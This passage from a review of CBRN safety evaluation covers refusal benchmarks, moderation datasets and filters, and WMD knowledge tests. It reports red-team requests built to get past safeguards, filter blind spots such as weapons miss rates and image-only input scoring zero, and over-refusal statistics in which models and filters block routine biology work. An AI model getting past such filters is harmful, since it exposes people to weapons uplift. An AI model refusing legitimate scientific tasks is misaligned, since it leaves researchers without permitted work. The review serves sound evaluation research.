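The weapons grade can also hide a failure on one type of weapon, because it combines five types. Reporting each type separately would solve this only if each had enough items. As in the earlier radiological example, a model that responds safely to all five nuclear requests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 45%. With 50 safe answers out of 50, the upper limit falls to about 6%. Even at that rate, a user who made 20 independent requests would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

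Pooling also gives every failure equal weight. In AILuminate's specialised advice category, giving financial advice without a disclaimer counts as a failure, and it lowers the overall score as much as enabling someone to create a nuclear weapon. Most safety benchmarks share this limitation. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 they reviewed (79%) used only or mainly pass-or-fail rates. Just 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled justification for their levels.

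They recommend combining severity with how likely a harm is in practice, as safety engineers do. This would be difficult for weapons of mass destruction because requests that could lead to a real attack are presumably very rare, and nobody can estimate how rare with much confidence. A tenfold error in that estimate would make the calculated risk wrong by the same factor. Even so, a rough severity weight would represent the stakes better than counting a missing disclaimer and a failure on a weapons request as equal.

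### FORTRESS and paired requests

FORTRESS covers three domains of national security and public safety: CBRNE, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. Knight and colleagues published 500 harmful requests in June 2025. Scale AI's public leaderboard for the benchmark, *Fortress* (2025), lists 1,010 requests in the full set, including those the company keeps private.

The public set's CBRNE requests include 65 about explosives, 47 about radiological or nuclear weapons, 37 about chemical weapons, and 30 about biological weapons. These add up to 179, one fewer than the stated total for the domain. Unusually, the combined radiological and nuclear category has more requests than either the chemical or the biological category.

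Experienced red teamers wrote the requests in FORTRESS to get past the safeguards of several leading models, and another expert reviewed each request. This makes it a harder test than a set of simple questions. The red teamers are experts in testing AI systems, but Knight and colleagues acknowledge that these testers lack the specialist knowledge of real malicious actors. The requests may therefore differ from what a trained chemist with bad intentions would ask.

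Each harmful request is paired with a benign one on a similar subject. In one pair about a famous robbery from 1950, the harmful request asks how the robbers could succeed with today's technology, and the benign one asks for an account of what happened. The benign requests measure over-refusal on these subjects.

Each reply gets a harm score out of 100 rather than a pass or fail. For each harmful request, the red teamers wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a reply contains particular kinds of harmful content. They intended the questions to pick out help beyond what a person could easily get from other sources. Three language models from different companies act as judges, and the majority decides the answer to each question. The harm score is the percentage of questions answered yes, so a reply with two yes answers out of five scores 40. A model's risk score is its average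 harm score over all the requests. On CBRNE replies, the judges agreed with human reviewers about 88% of the time.

A model can get a risk score of 50 by fully answering half the requests and refusing the rest, or by partially answering all of them. Fully answering a few weapons requests might be much more dangerous than giving many incomplete replies, so the distribution of harm scores matters as well as the average.

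Knight and colleagues tested 26 models released between May 2024 and April 2025. The average risk score was 42.4, and the average over-refusal rate, the share of benign requests that a model refused, was 4.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14.1, but refused 21.8% of the benign requests. DeepSeek-R1 was at the other extreme, with a risk score of 78.1 and an over-refusal rate of 0.6%. Models with lower risk scores tended to refuse more benign requests, but the size of the tradeoff varied. OpenAI's o1 had a risk score of 21.7, only somewhat higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but refused far fewer benign requests, 5.2%.

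By 19 September 2025, Scale AI's leaderboard listed slightly different figures, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 12.96 and DeepSeek-R1 at 74.39. It ranks models by overall risk score, so readers need the paper to see how a model did on weapons.

Knight and colleagues give a CBRNE domain score for five open-weight models, and each is within 2.5 points of that model's overall score. The breakdown by weapon type is more informative. They found biological requests particularly difficult for most models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a risk score of 70.2 on them. On ALERT a year earlier, chemical weapons had the worst results of the CBRN classes. The difference suggests that the weapon type with the worst results depends on the test, and that a result for one type should not be assumed to apply to another. It doesn't show that models became worse at handling biological requests, because the two benchmarks used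 different requests, models and judges.

These breakdowns rely on very few requests. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 3.57 on illegal weapons, a separate group under political violence and terrorism. That group has only nine requests, so one fully harmful reply would have added about 11 points, yet Knight and colleagues cite the score as a sign of robust defences. The 30 biological requests are a better but still small sample. Most overall scores on the leaderboard have margins of error of about two to three and a half points, and a score from 30 requests would have a margin several times as wide.

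Knight and colleagues also calculated the risk score for an attacker who could pick the most harmful of the 26 models' replies to each request. It was 89.0, higher than the score of any single model. A developer whose own model refuses reliably may therefore do little to stop someone who has access to a less careful competitor's model.

Every FORTRESS request is a fixed, single message about a predefined harm. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of their 210 benchmarks also tested only for known, predefined risks. SOSBench, also from 2025, sorts its requests by scientific field, including chemistry, biology and physics. This suits a test of dangerous scientific help, but the physics category doesn't correspond to any one weapon type, so finding out how many requests concern nuclear weapons would require counting them individually.

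### Over-refusal in multi-step work

By 2026, many people were using language models as agents, which work through tasks in many steps and can open files and run software. Over-refusal is a bigger problem for agents because one refusal can end the whole task. An agent with a 3% chance of refusing at each step would fail to finish a 20-step task about 46% of the time, assuming the steps were independent.

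*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, July 2026) tests this for biology only. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 red-team tasks, which are fictional projects with a concealed hazard. The agent can discover the hazard only by analysing the material that comes with the task, so recognising suspicious words is not enough. The table compares the benchmark's coverage with that of the others with known item counts.

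| Benchmark | Source | Weapon types named | Harmful items per type | Separate score published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | Tedeschi and colleagues | Chemical; biological; nuclear and radioactive together | 216; 213; 161 (calculated from the scores) | Yes, for each of the three classes |
| MLCommons v0.5 | Vidgen and colleagues | All four, plus high-yield explosives | 2,290 for all five together, including 720 from ordinary users | One score for all five |
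| AILuminate v1.0 | Ghosh and colleagues | All four, plus high-yield explosives | 1,000 practice and 1,000 hidden for all five together | One grade for all five |
| FORTRESS, public set | Knight and colleagues | Chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear together; explosives | 37; 30; 47; 65 | Yes, for each of the four groups |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | Wintermute and colleagues | Biological only | 46 | Yes |

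None of the five has a separate score for nuclear weapons or for radiological weapons. The reasons appear later, with the other evidence on these two types.

Wintermute and colleagues tested ten models in 16 combinations of model and harness, the software that lets a model use tools. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with a hidden hazard. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Claude Opus models refused the most on both kinds of task.

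Combinations that refused many hazardous tasks also refused many routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rates, so a high refusal rate on the hazardous tasks doesn't mean that a model recognized the hazards. Wintermute and colleagues think the safeguards were mostly reacting to the wording of requests. Routine biology papers are full of words such as "pathogen", while the hazardous tasks avoid the most obvious warning words.

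Many of the refusals came from content filters, which blocked requests before the model processed them. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined another 4%. Users see a refusal either way, but developers can adjust a filter without retraining the model. Training a model to detect hazards in complex data is much harder.

The routine tasks are legitimate but not perfectly safe, and Wintermute and colleagues don't claim that an ideal agent would accept them all. A public chatbot might reasonably refuse more of them than one that serves only verified scientists. The researchers use the routine refusal rate to measure how strict a system is, and leave developers to decide how strict it should be.

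In a second version of the test, agents had to judge whether a task raised a biosecurity concern instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when they were asked to do the work. This somewhat supports the idea that models can notice more when they have room to reason. But filters blocked so many tasks that few of the models' own decisions remained to study, and Wintermute and colleagues call the estimates preliminary. Even at the higher rate, the agents missed about four in five of the hidden hazards or never got far enough to look for them.

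Wintermute and colleagues list only two affiliations, the companies American Wetware and LatchBio, and the agents ran on LatchBio's evaluation platform. Companies that want to use AI in biological research have a commercial interest in showing that models refuse too much. Outside researchers can't easily check the choice of tasks, because the public release contains only two of the 107, one of each kind, and access to the rest is restricted for biosecurity reasons.

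## Moderation datasets and filters from 2023 to 2026

Content filters caused many of the refusals in BioSecBench-Refusal. A filter learns what to block from labelled texts, so the classes its builders chose limit the distinctions it can make. In 2023 the best-known public datasets had no class for weapons of mass destruction. Texts about these weapons shared a label with texts about guns or drugs, or had no specific label.

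### Weapons as part of a wider class

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sorts question-answer pairs into 14 classes of harm. One class is "Drug Abuse, Weapons, Banned Substance", so a pair about cannabis and a pair about a nuclear device would get the same tag. A pair can have several tags, and some weapons pairs are probably also tagged "Terrorism, Organized Crime".

BeaverTails has 99,734 different prompt-answer pairs, built on 16,851 different prompts, or 333,963 labelled pairs if each is counted once for every annotator who judged it. Alpaca-7B, a small and fairly weak model, wrote the answers. It is unlikely to have written many competent answers about biological weapons, so a filter trained on BeaverTails has probably learned to recognise answers that are willing to help more than answers that would be useful.

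*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced Meta's first filter for chatbots, which grouped guns with other weapons in a class called "Guns & Illegal Weapons". The definition listed explosives, biological agents and chemical weapons as examples of illegal weapons, but didn't mention radiological or nuclear weapons. Of the 13,997 prompts with replies in the dataset, 166 prompts (1.2%) and 222 replies (1.6%) belong to this class. Inan and colleagues trained the filter on three quarters of the data, which would include about 125 prompts from this class, an unknown share of them about guns. Tedeschi and colleagues later used Llama Guard to judge replies about nuclear weapons, which its original definition leaves out.

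Both datasets, like ALERT, took prompts from the conversations that Anthropic's crowdworkers had in 2021 and 2022, so a small group of lay people influenced several filters and at least one of the benchmarks that use them. The shared source also causes overlap between training and test data. When Meta tested its next filter, Llama Guard 2, it found that some BeaverTails test items overlapped with its own training data, and it had to divide the data again to get a fair score.

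*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has no weapons label. It labels 10,166 messages that people typed into a public chatbot in the spring of 2023, marking whether each was toxic and whether it was an attempt to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content. To save work, Lin, Wang and colleagues ran the first 7,599 messages through Perspective, Jigsaw's rating tool, and accepted 4,668 low-scoring ones as non-toxic without annotating them.

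In a trial, this shortcut missed only one of 48 toxic messages. But the trial measured offensive content, and a polite request for help with a weapon would probably get a low Perspective score. The researchers later used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages that the annotators had missed, which may have caught a few such requests. Those requests would still have been labeled "toxic" along with the insults, so nobody could count them separately.

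### The new classes of 2024

In April 2024, Meta reorganized Llama Guard's classes to follow the MLCommons taxonomy. Llama Guard 2 adopted the taxonomy's "Indiscriminate Weapons" class, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as high-yield explosives. Guns were removed from the weapons class, and the production of unlicensed firearms was placed under "Non-Violent Crimes".

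Meta published two versions of the new rule for Llama Guard 2. The model card, which describes the filter, keeps the MLCommons wording, which covers content that enables, encourages or endorses the creation of these weapons. The instructions that developers can paste into the filter, in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, cover only content that "enables the creation of weapons of mass destruction". A speech that urged a government to build nuclear weapons but had no technical content would violate only the model card's version. Two studies that used Llama Guard 2 with different versions of the rule could therefore count different texts as violations.

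The same model card reports a separate error rate for the weapons class, which is rare. Llama Guard 2 passed 26.3% of the harmful weapons replies as safe, compared with 4.2% of those about violent crimes. Meta counted a reply as missed only if the filter did not flag it under any class. The filter's overall F1 score of 0.915 does not show the difference between classes.

Meta doesn't explain the high miss rate, but a shortage of examples is a plausible cause. Llama Guard 2's training data built on the first Llama Guard's, which had 89 prompts on self-harm, 166 on weapons and 1,750 on violence and hate. The new filter missed 27.7% of self-harm replies, close to its rate for weapons, and a much smaller share of those about violent crimes. This comparison is only suggestive, because the old and new classes don't match exactly and Meta added other data. The miss rate also depends on the threshold,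 the estimated probability of harm at which the filter flags a text. Meta tried to keep false alarms low, and the false-positive rate for weapons was just 0.1%. A developer more concerned about missing weapons content than about false alarms could lower the threshold.

OpenAI's 2022 moderation taxonomy had no class for help with wrongdoing. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, published on 26 September 2024, announced two. The class "illicit" covers instructions or advice on how to commit wrongdoing, and "illicit/violent" covers the same where the wrongdoing includes violence. In OpenAI's current guide, "illicit/violent" also covers references to "procuring a weapon".

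Neither definition names any of the four CBRN types. A request for help with a chemical weapon should now trigger a flag, which is an improvement on the 2022 classes, but the result would look the same as for a request about a handgun. Both classes also apply only to text. If a developer submits only an image, the tool returns a score of zero for both classes without checking it, so a zero does not rule out illicit content such as a picture of written instructions.

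WildGuard, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, has about 92,000 labelled examples and 13 risk categories, including cyberattacks, fraud and private information. None of the categories is for weapons, so requests about WMD have to fit under headings such as violence or assistance with illegal activities. The WildGuard filter gives yes-or-no answers on whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal, but it doesn't name a risk category.

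NVIDIA's Aegis data has a weapons class but not one for WMD. The guidelines in *Aegis2.0* (2025) group firearms and other illegal weapons together and list biological agents as an example of the latter, so text about biological agents belongs in the weapons class and gets no separate tag. Under these guidelines, a model may discuss arguments about firearm ownership but may not help anyone make or use an illegal weapon.

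### Filters from 2025 and 2026

Later filters have improved in other ways, such as handling images and more languages, but their weapons classes have hardly changed. Llama Guard 3 (July 2024) and Llama Guard 4 (29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b*) both keep the class from Llama Guard 2. Meta stopped giving error rates for each class in the model cards. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) breaks down Llama Guard 3's results by class, but it groups all indiscriminate weapons into one class.

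The overall scores that replaced them are hard to interpret. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* reports that the filter catches 93.1% of harmful English replies and wrongly flags 4.0% of harmless ones. *Llama Guard 4 12B* reports that the newer filter catches 69% and wrongly flags 11%, which Meta describes as an improvement over Llama Guard 3 of four percentage points in recall and three in false alarms. Llama Guard 3 must therefore have caught about 65% and wrongly flagged about 14% on the newer test. Its results on these two private Meta tests differ so much that neither reliably predicts how it would handle weapons content elsewhere.

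The Llama Guard 4 figure is also an average over 13 equally weighted classes. A filter could miss every weapons text and still average 69% if it caught about 75% of the texts in each of the other 12 classes. In the seven other languages that Meta tested, average recall was 43%.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, from 2025, uses a much larger collection of 1.19 million labelled prompts and replies, according to *The Forgotten Shield* (2026). It has no class for WMD, and its category for violent content includes instructions for making or obtaining weapons. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic models, describes the filter's output as a safety label, a harm category and, for replies, whether the model refused.

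Qwen3Guard labels a text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". The third label is for texts on which reasonable policies differ, probably including many on the history or science of weapons. Developers can choose to count controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On one test in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a version with 4 billion parameters had an F1 score of 84.8 in strict mode and 40.5 in loose mode. The report's average scores use the better mode for each test, but a developer may have to pick one mode for all real traffic.

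Other recent filters let the user write the rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released as open-weight models in October 2025, has no fixed categories. A developer gives it a written policy along with the text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) labels prompts and replies separately, and its category names also depend on the policy in its instructions. In 2023, Inan and colleagues had already built Llama Guard to accept new categories.

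A developer could add separate tags for radiological and nuclear weapons to this kind of filter by changing its written policy, without retraining it. The developer would still need labelled texts to check whether the filter applies the new tags correctly. A quickly written policy may look precise but have no measured error rate. If the policy omits WMD, the filter may fail to flag content about them.

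The table lists the classes and the numbers of labelled examples. It gives a weapons-class count only for the first Llama Guard; the other figures cover whole datasets.

| Dataset or filter | Source | Class that covers weapons | Weapon types named | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, 2023 | Ji and colleagues | Drug Abuse, Weapons, Banned Substance | None in the class name | 333,963 in all classes |
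| ToxicChat, 2023 | Lin and colleagues | None | None | 10,166 messages, with no weapons labels |
| Llama Guard, 2023 | Inan and colleagues | Guns & Illegal Weapons | Chemical, biological, explosives | 166 prompts and 222 replies in this class |
| Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, 2024–2025 | Meta | Indiscriminate Weapons | All four CBRN types, high-yield explosives | No count in the model cards |
| WildGuard, 2024 | Allen Institute for AI | None | None | About 92,000 in all classes |
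| OpenAI moderation tool, since September 2024 | OpenAI | illicit/violent | None | No count in the guide |
| Aegis 2.0, 2025 | *Aegis2.0* | Guns and Illegal Weapons | Biological | About 34,000 in all classes |
| Qwen3Guard, 2025 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Violent | None | 1.19 million in all classes |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3, 2025 | NVIDIA | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy | Not comparable |
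| gpt-oss-safeguard, 2025 | OpenAI | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy | Not comparable |

### What the labels decide

Class definitions determine whether a filter flags texts that discuss weapons for a good reason. Llama Guard 2 follows MLCommons in accepting a history of a nuclear programme. The first Llama Guard's rule is broader. It covers anything that "could help" people plan or carry out specific weapons crimes, and a cautious annotator could apply that to a detailed history. OpenAI's tool might flag an account of an atomic bombing because its "violence" class covers content that depicts death or injury. If a technical explanation depicted neither, one of the illicit classes would have to catch it.

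Laboratory safety advice, such as how to store a toxic chemical, is harder to classify because it is meant to prevent harm but resembles the texts that a weapons class should catch. The Llama Guard class definitions don't mention such advice, so annotators have to decide how to label it, and the filter then predicts the label they would have chosen. Meta tried to reduce false alarms in Llama Guard 3 by adding harmless prompts that language models tend to reject to the training data. Similar examples from chemistry and biology could teach a filter the difference, but Meta doesn't report how many of its examples came from those fields.

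A filter's score can depend more on where a dataset draws the line between safe and unsafe text than on the filter's design. Meta notes that BeaverTails has a lower bar for calling a text unsafe than Llama Guard 2 does. When Meta trained Llama Guard 2 further on BeaverTails labels, its F1 score on that dataset rose from 0.736 to 0.852, and its false-positive rate rose from 5.9% to 10.1%. The filter had learned a stricter policy, which is an improvement only if one prefers that policy.

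Labels also differ in whether they describe the prompt, the reply or the two together. In BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues label each question and answer as a pair, and call the pair safe if the answer neutralises the risk. A request for a biological weapon followed by a firm refusal is therefore labelled safe. *The Forgotten Shield* gives a similar example, in which Qwen3Guard labels a refusal to explain how to make a bomb "safe".

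Labels for prompt-answer pairs give a prompt filter contradictory training data. In the smaller release of BeaverTails, about three quarters of the prompts have three different answers, so the same harmful question can be labeled safe once and unsafe twice. *CourtGuard* (2026), which compares safety labels under different policies, identifies this mismatch as a major reason labels flip when a researcher applies another dataset's rules.

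Inan and colleagues avoided the problem by labeling prompts and replies separately. Their annotators put 222 replies and 166 prompts in the weapons class, so at least 56 of those replies must have followed prompts outside it. A filter that read only prompts could have missed these replies.

Checking the prompt can stop a harmful exchange before the model writes anything. Meta found in some internal tests that checking prompts with Llama Guard 4 reduced unsafe replies more than checking replies did, but also led to more refusals overall. A filter that reads replies gives the model a chance to respond safely to a harmful question, but it can still flag a safe answer. OpenAI warns that its tool may flag a refusal that discusses harmful content, and advises developers not to treat the scores as automatic decisions to block.

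### One class or several

If a test set labels all weapons texts with a single tag, its results don't show a filter's miss rate for each weapon type. Pooled scores in refusal benchmarks have the same problem. Suppose a test set has 80 harmful texts about chemical weapons, 10 about biological weapons and 10 about nuclear weapons, and a filter misses 26 of the 100, about the rate that Meta reported for Llama Guard 2. Those 26 could include all 10 nuclear texts or none of them.

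More generally, if a test contains *N* weapons texts, *n* of them about nuclear weapons, and the filter misses *m* of the *N*, the number of missed nuclear texts lies between the larger of 0 and *m* − (*N* − *n*), and the smaller of *m* and *n*. For the 80 chemical texts in this example, the same formula gives between 6 and 26 misses, or 7.5% to 32.5%. The pooled figure therefore narrows the possible miss rate for the most common type in the test, but hardly at all for the rare ones. Readers can't calculate even these limits unless they know the number of texts of each type.

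A miss rate for weapons is even harder to calculate when a filter gives only a safe/unsafe label, as WildGuard does, because its misses on weapons are counted together with those on fraud, hate speech and everything else. The labels on the test texts matter more than the filter's, though. If testers knew which texts were about nuclear weapons, they could publish a miss rate for those texts even for a filter that answers only "safe" or "unsafe".

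A text tagged "Indiscriminate Weapons" doesn't necessarily concern a CBRN weapon. In Meta's example for Llama Guard 4, the filter assigns this tag to a one-line question about making an unspecified type of bomb. If users ask about ordinary bombs more often than about anything radiological, a count of these tags in real traffic would mostly measure interest in explosives.

Research on refusals now uses the weapons class too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (August 2026) sorts its results into the 14 classes of Llama Guard 3. Variants of Claude Opus 4.6 refused as few as 50% of the weapons requests, though they refused 100% of requests in several of the most severe categories. The pooled figure does not show whether the models help with some weapon types or whether half of the requests were harmless enough to answer.

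The strongest practical argument for broad classes is the shortage of examples. If the 166 weapons prompts in the first Llama Guard dataset had been divided equally among guns, explosives and the four CBRN types, each would have had about 28 prompts, with seven of those in the test set. That is too few to train or test a reliable classifier. A shared class also lets a filter use what the types have in common, such as a user's stated wish to cause mass casualties.

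Annotators should also find it easier to agree on a broad class. If they have to label a toxin as either chemical or biological, for example, they may disagree even though the choice doesn't affect whether the text is dangerous. Even on the basic question of safe or unsafe, BeaverTails annotators agreed 81.68% of the time. ToxicChat annotators agreed on 96.11% of a trial set, but they were four researchers working together on a simpler question.

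These arguments are much stronger for training filters than for testing them. A developer can train a filter on one broad class and still label each test text with the weapon types it concerns. Annotators can label a text about a toxin as both chemical and biological, since classes can overlap, as they already do in BeaverTails. ALERT similarly groups its three WMD classes with firearms and other weapons under the broad heading "Guns & Illegal Weapons". Unlike splitting a broad class, merging narrow ones doesn't require anyone to read the texts again.

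Separate scores are informative only if the test set has enough texts of each type. Fifty per type is a modest number for companies that label tens of thousands, and requests don't need correct technical information to test whether a filter recognises them. Replies are more difficult because a realistic harmful reply is itself an information hazard. Although that is a good reason to keep the test replies private, it is a weak reason to withhold the separate scores.

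### Filters for CBRN content alone

Some developers have built filters for weapons of mass destruction only, separate from their general moderation tools. The best documented are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, described in an early 2025 paper. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. A language model uses the list to generate examples of both kinds, and Anthropic uses these to train one classifier for prompts and another for replies. The second checks each reply as it is written and can stop it partway through.

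This method avoids the shortage of examples that limited the first Llama Guard, because Anthropic can generate as many as it wants on a rare subject. It can also generate harmless examples that resemble dangerous ones, such as ordinary chemistry questions. But artificial examples reflect the model that generated them and the people who wrote the list, so the training data may omit a dangerous kind of question, and any test made the same way may omit it too.

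In Anthropic's main automated test, a model without the classifiers answered 86% of a large set of artificial requests designed to get past its safeguards, and a model with them answered 4.4%. The classifiers raised the refusal rate in a sample of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer version, which judges each reply together with the conversation before it, refused 0.05% of real traffic and cost much less to run.

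These false-alarm rates are shares of all traffic, and most people who use a chatbot never ask about anything close to a weapon. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1% of conversations concern the areas of chemistry and biology that such a filter monitors, and that all the extra refusals fall on those conversations. An overall increase of 0.38 percentage points would then mean refusing another 38% of them, and a rate of 0.05% would mean refusing 5%. A scientist would need the rate for scientific work, which an average over all traffic doesn't provide.

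In 2025 OpenAI described a two-stage system for biology, in which a fast classifier picks out messages on biological subjects and a slower reasoning model then judges whether their content is dangerous. The classifier can flag many harmless messages as long as the reasoning model clears them. It is uncertain how well the system works for specialists, given how many routine tasks OpenAI's filter blocked in BioSecBench-Refusal.

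Anthropic has also worked with a US agency on a classifier for nuclear content. The headline figures for its general CBRN filters combine all the weapon types covered, so, like those for Llama Guard's single class, they don't show how well the filters handle each type. Anthropic could presumably calculate separate rates, because it writes the list that the examples come from and knows which entry each example illustrates.

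## Knowledge tests in biology and chemistry from 2024 to 2026

Knowledge tests measure whether a model has dangerous knowledge, while refusal benchmarks and filters test whether dangerous answers reach the user. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is one of the most widely used knowledge tests, though more than half of its questions are about hacking.

### How researchers built WMDP

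Academics and technical consultants wrote WMDP's four-option questions at a cost of more than $200,000. The version in Li and colleagues' paper has 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 412 on chemistry and 2,225 on cybersecurity. Developers now use a public set with 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions, so scores from 2024 and 2026 may not come from exactly the same test.

The questions are based on a threat model for each field, which describes the stages an attacker would have to go through and where a language model might help. In biology the stages run from planning to release, and in chemistry from obtaining materials to using the weapon. Each question is meant to be one that someone working through those stages would need to answer.

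Many such questions were too dangerous to publish, so three types of proxy question took their place. Precursor questions cover something a person has to learn before the dangerous knowledge, neighbour questions cover something similar but less hazardous, and component questions cover one part of the whole. For the library chatbot, if the secret is how the miller's sister forged the will, a precursor question might be about where she learned legal phrasing, a neighbour question about how another character forged a letter, and a component question about the seal on the will.

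At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. Experts also flagged questions they considered sensitive, and the team removed them. For biology and chemistry, two more specialists judged whether each question revealed sensitive information, and outside lawyers helped the team check the whole set against US export controls. These precautions make the test less likely to spread dangerous information, but they also make it a weaker proxy for the knowledge it is meant to represent.

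The chemistry part covers explosives as well as chemical weapons, so its score combines two weapon types that CBRNE lists keep separate. Its largest group of questions, 130 of 412, covers general knowledge about the materials and their properties. The biology part mostly covers agents that spread from person to person and could cause a pandemic, so a model's biology score is weaker evidence about agents that don't spread between people.

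### Does the proxy work?

Li and colleagues checked whether scores on the proxy questions track scores on more dangerous ones, using 122 biology questions they had removed as sensitive. Two openly available models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, each scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones.

They then repeated the comparison after unlearning, which is extra training meant to remove selected knowledge from a model. Their method changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text, by minimising

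L = L_forget + α × L_retain.

L_forget is small when the activations on hazardous texts have shifted towards those of a novice. L_retain is small when the activations on ordinary texts have stayed the same, and α sets the weight of L_retain. After this training, Zephyr's score on the public biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and Yi's from 76.3% to 30.9%, both close to chance. Their scores on the withheld questions fell by similar amounts.

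This is encouraging but weak evidence. Two models, each tested before and after unlearning, provide only four comparisons, two with high scores and two with scores near chance. Many tests of related biology would probably have shown the same pattern. Zephyr's score also fell from 52.4% to 22.9% on the virology questions in MMLU, a general exam for language models that was not designed to measure weapons knowledge. A stronger check would use dozens of models with a wide range of scores and test whether WMDP scores predict results on the withheld questions better than scores on a general biology exam do.

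The sample is also small, at 122 questions. With a score of around 70%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference between the two sets. The withheld questions came from the same project and used the same format, so close agreement mostly shows that removing them didn't change the character of the test. All the withheld questions were about biology, so the chemistry part hasn't had even this limited validation.

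### Shortcuts and open books

A model can also do well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing the longest answer to every WMDP biology question gives a score of 46%. Question writers often make the correct answer longer because it has to be precise enough to be clearly right.

A model that guesses by picking the longest option can reach the same score with less knowledge. If guesses succeed at a rate *f*, the share of questions answered from knowledge is (score − *f*)/(1 − *f*). With blind guessing, *f* is 25%, and Zephyr's original score of 65.5% would imply that it answered 54% of the questions from knowledge. If Zephyr chose the longest option whenever it lacked the answer, *f* could be as high as 46%, which would lower that share to 36%. Nobody knows how much Zephyr relied on length, so the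 true share could be anywhere in that range.

The shortcut also casts some doubt on the unlearning results. A model that had lost only its biological knowledge could still score about 46% by choosing the longest answers, but the unlearned models scored around 30%. Either they had never used the shortcut or unlearning had damaged more than their biological knowledge. In other tests by Li and colleagues, one unlearned model produced gibberish when they tried to extract an answer from it, which gives some support to the second explanation.

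O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the biology test. For the first, they showed three other models only the answer options, without the questions, and dropped every item the models still got right. This left 868 questions, so they removed about 32% if they started from the usual public set of 1,273. Three models guessing independently would all be right on only about 20 of those 1,273 questions (1 in 64), so the answer options in most of the dropped items probably contained real clues.

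The second version has 1,076 questions. The tester presents each answer to the model separately and measures the probability the model assigns to it, so the model can't compare the answers' lengths or rule out the odd one.

O'Brien and colleagues used these tests to study models they had trained from scratch on filtered data. The documents their strong filter removed, 8.42% of the main training set, all contained terms linked to hazardous biology. The resulting models scored at about chance on the second version, with no apparent loss of general ability. They still did somewhat better than chance on the ordinary multiple-choice format, which suggests that some shortcuts remained after the first clean-up.

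Another experiment weakens Li and colleagues' argument that a model with a low WMDP score probably can't help a malicious user. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions with the help of a language model and gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to each one. The models did well, so a low WMDP score is weaker evidence of safety for a model that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the user could run the same search without the model, so the uplift might be small. But a model could still save the user time or explain a passage they wouldn't have understood.

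### From facts to laboratory problems

WMDP mostly tests recall. The WMDP paper acknowledges that a model might have memorised many answers, because many biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the model's training data. Most later tests are meant to measure practical skill, for example by having the model work out why an experiment failed.

An early example is ProtocolQA, part of a 2024 suite of biology research tasks called LAB-Bench. Each question presents a published laboratory procedure with a step changed or removed, along with the disappointing result, and the model chooses the right correction from a list. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists 82 questions, while *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) lists 108. The two companies may have used different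 subsets, so their scores are not directly comparable.

In BioLP-bench, also from 2024, the model reads a procedure that contains several harmless changes and one serious error, and has to identify the error in its own words instead of choosing from a list. Another language model grades the answer. The 800 items all derive from 11 procedures, so knowing one procedure well could improve a model's score on dozens of items.

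In 2025 the non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. Random guessing succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements and about 0.1% with ten.

Krishna and colleagues note that expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on the VCT, even with internet access. All-or-nothing scoring lowers such averages because one wrong judgement fails the whole question. Suppose a question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly 80% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the expert's chance of getting the whole question right is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A model that judges 90% of statements correctly would have a chance of 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so it would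 score about twice as high as the expert while being only 10 percentage points more accurate on individual statements.

The format matters in Meta's private tests too. Meta and outside experts wrote 200 questions with one correct answer and 100 with several, all about laboratory work on harmless organisms that resemble dangerous ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 76.5% on the single-answer questions and 42.2% on the multiple-answer ones. The two sets differ in content as well as format, but a 34-point gap is a good reason not to compare percentages across tests.

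### The tests of 2026

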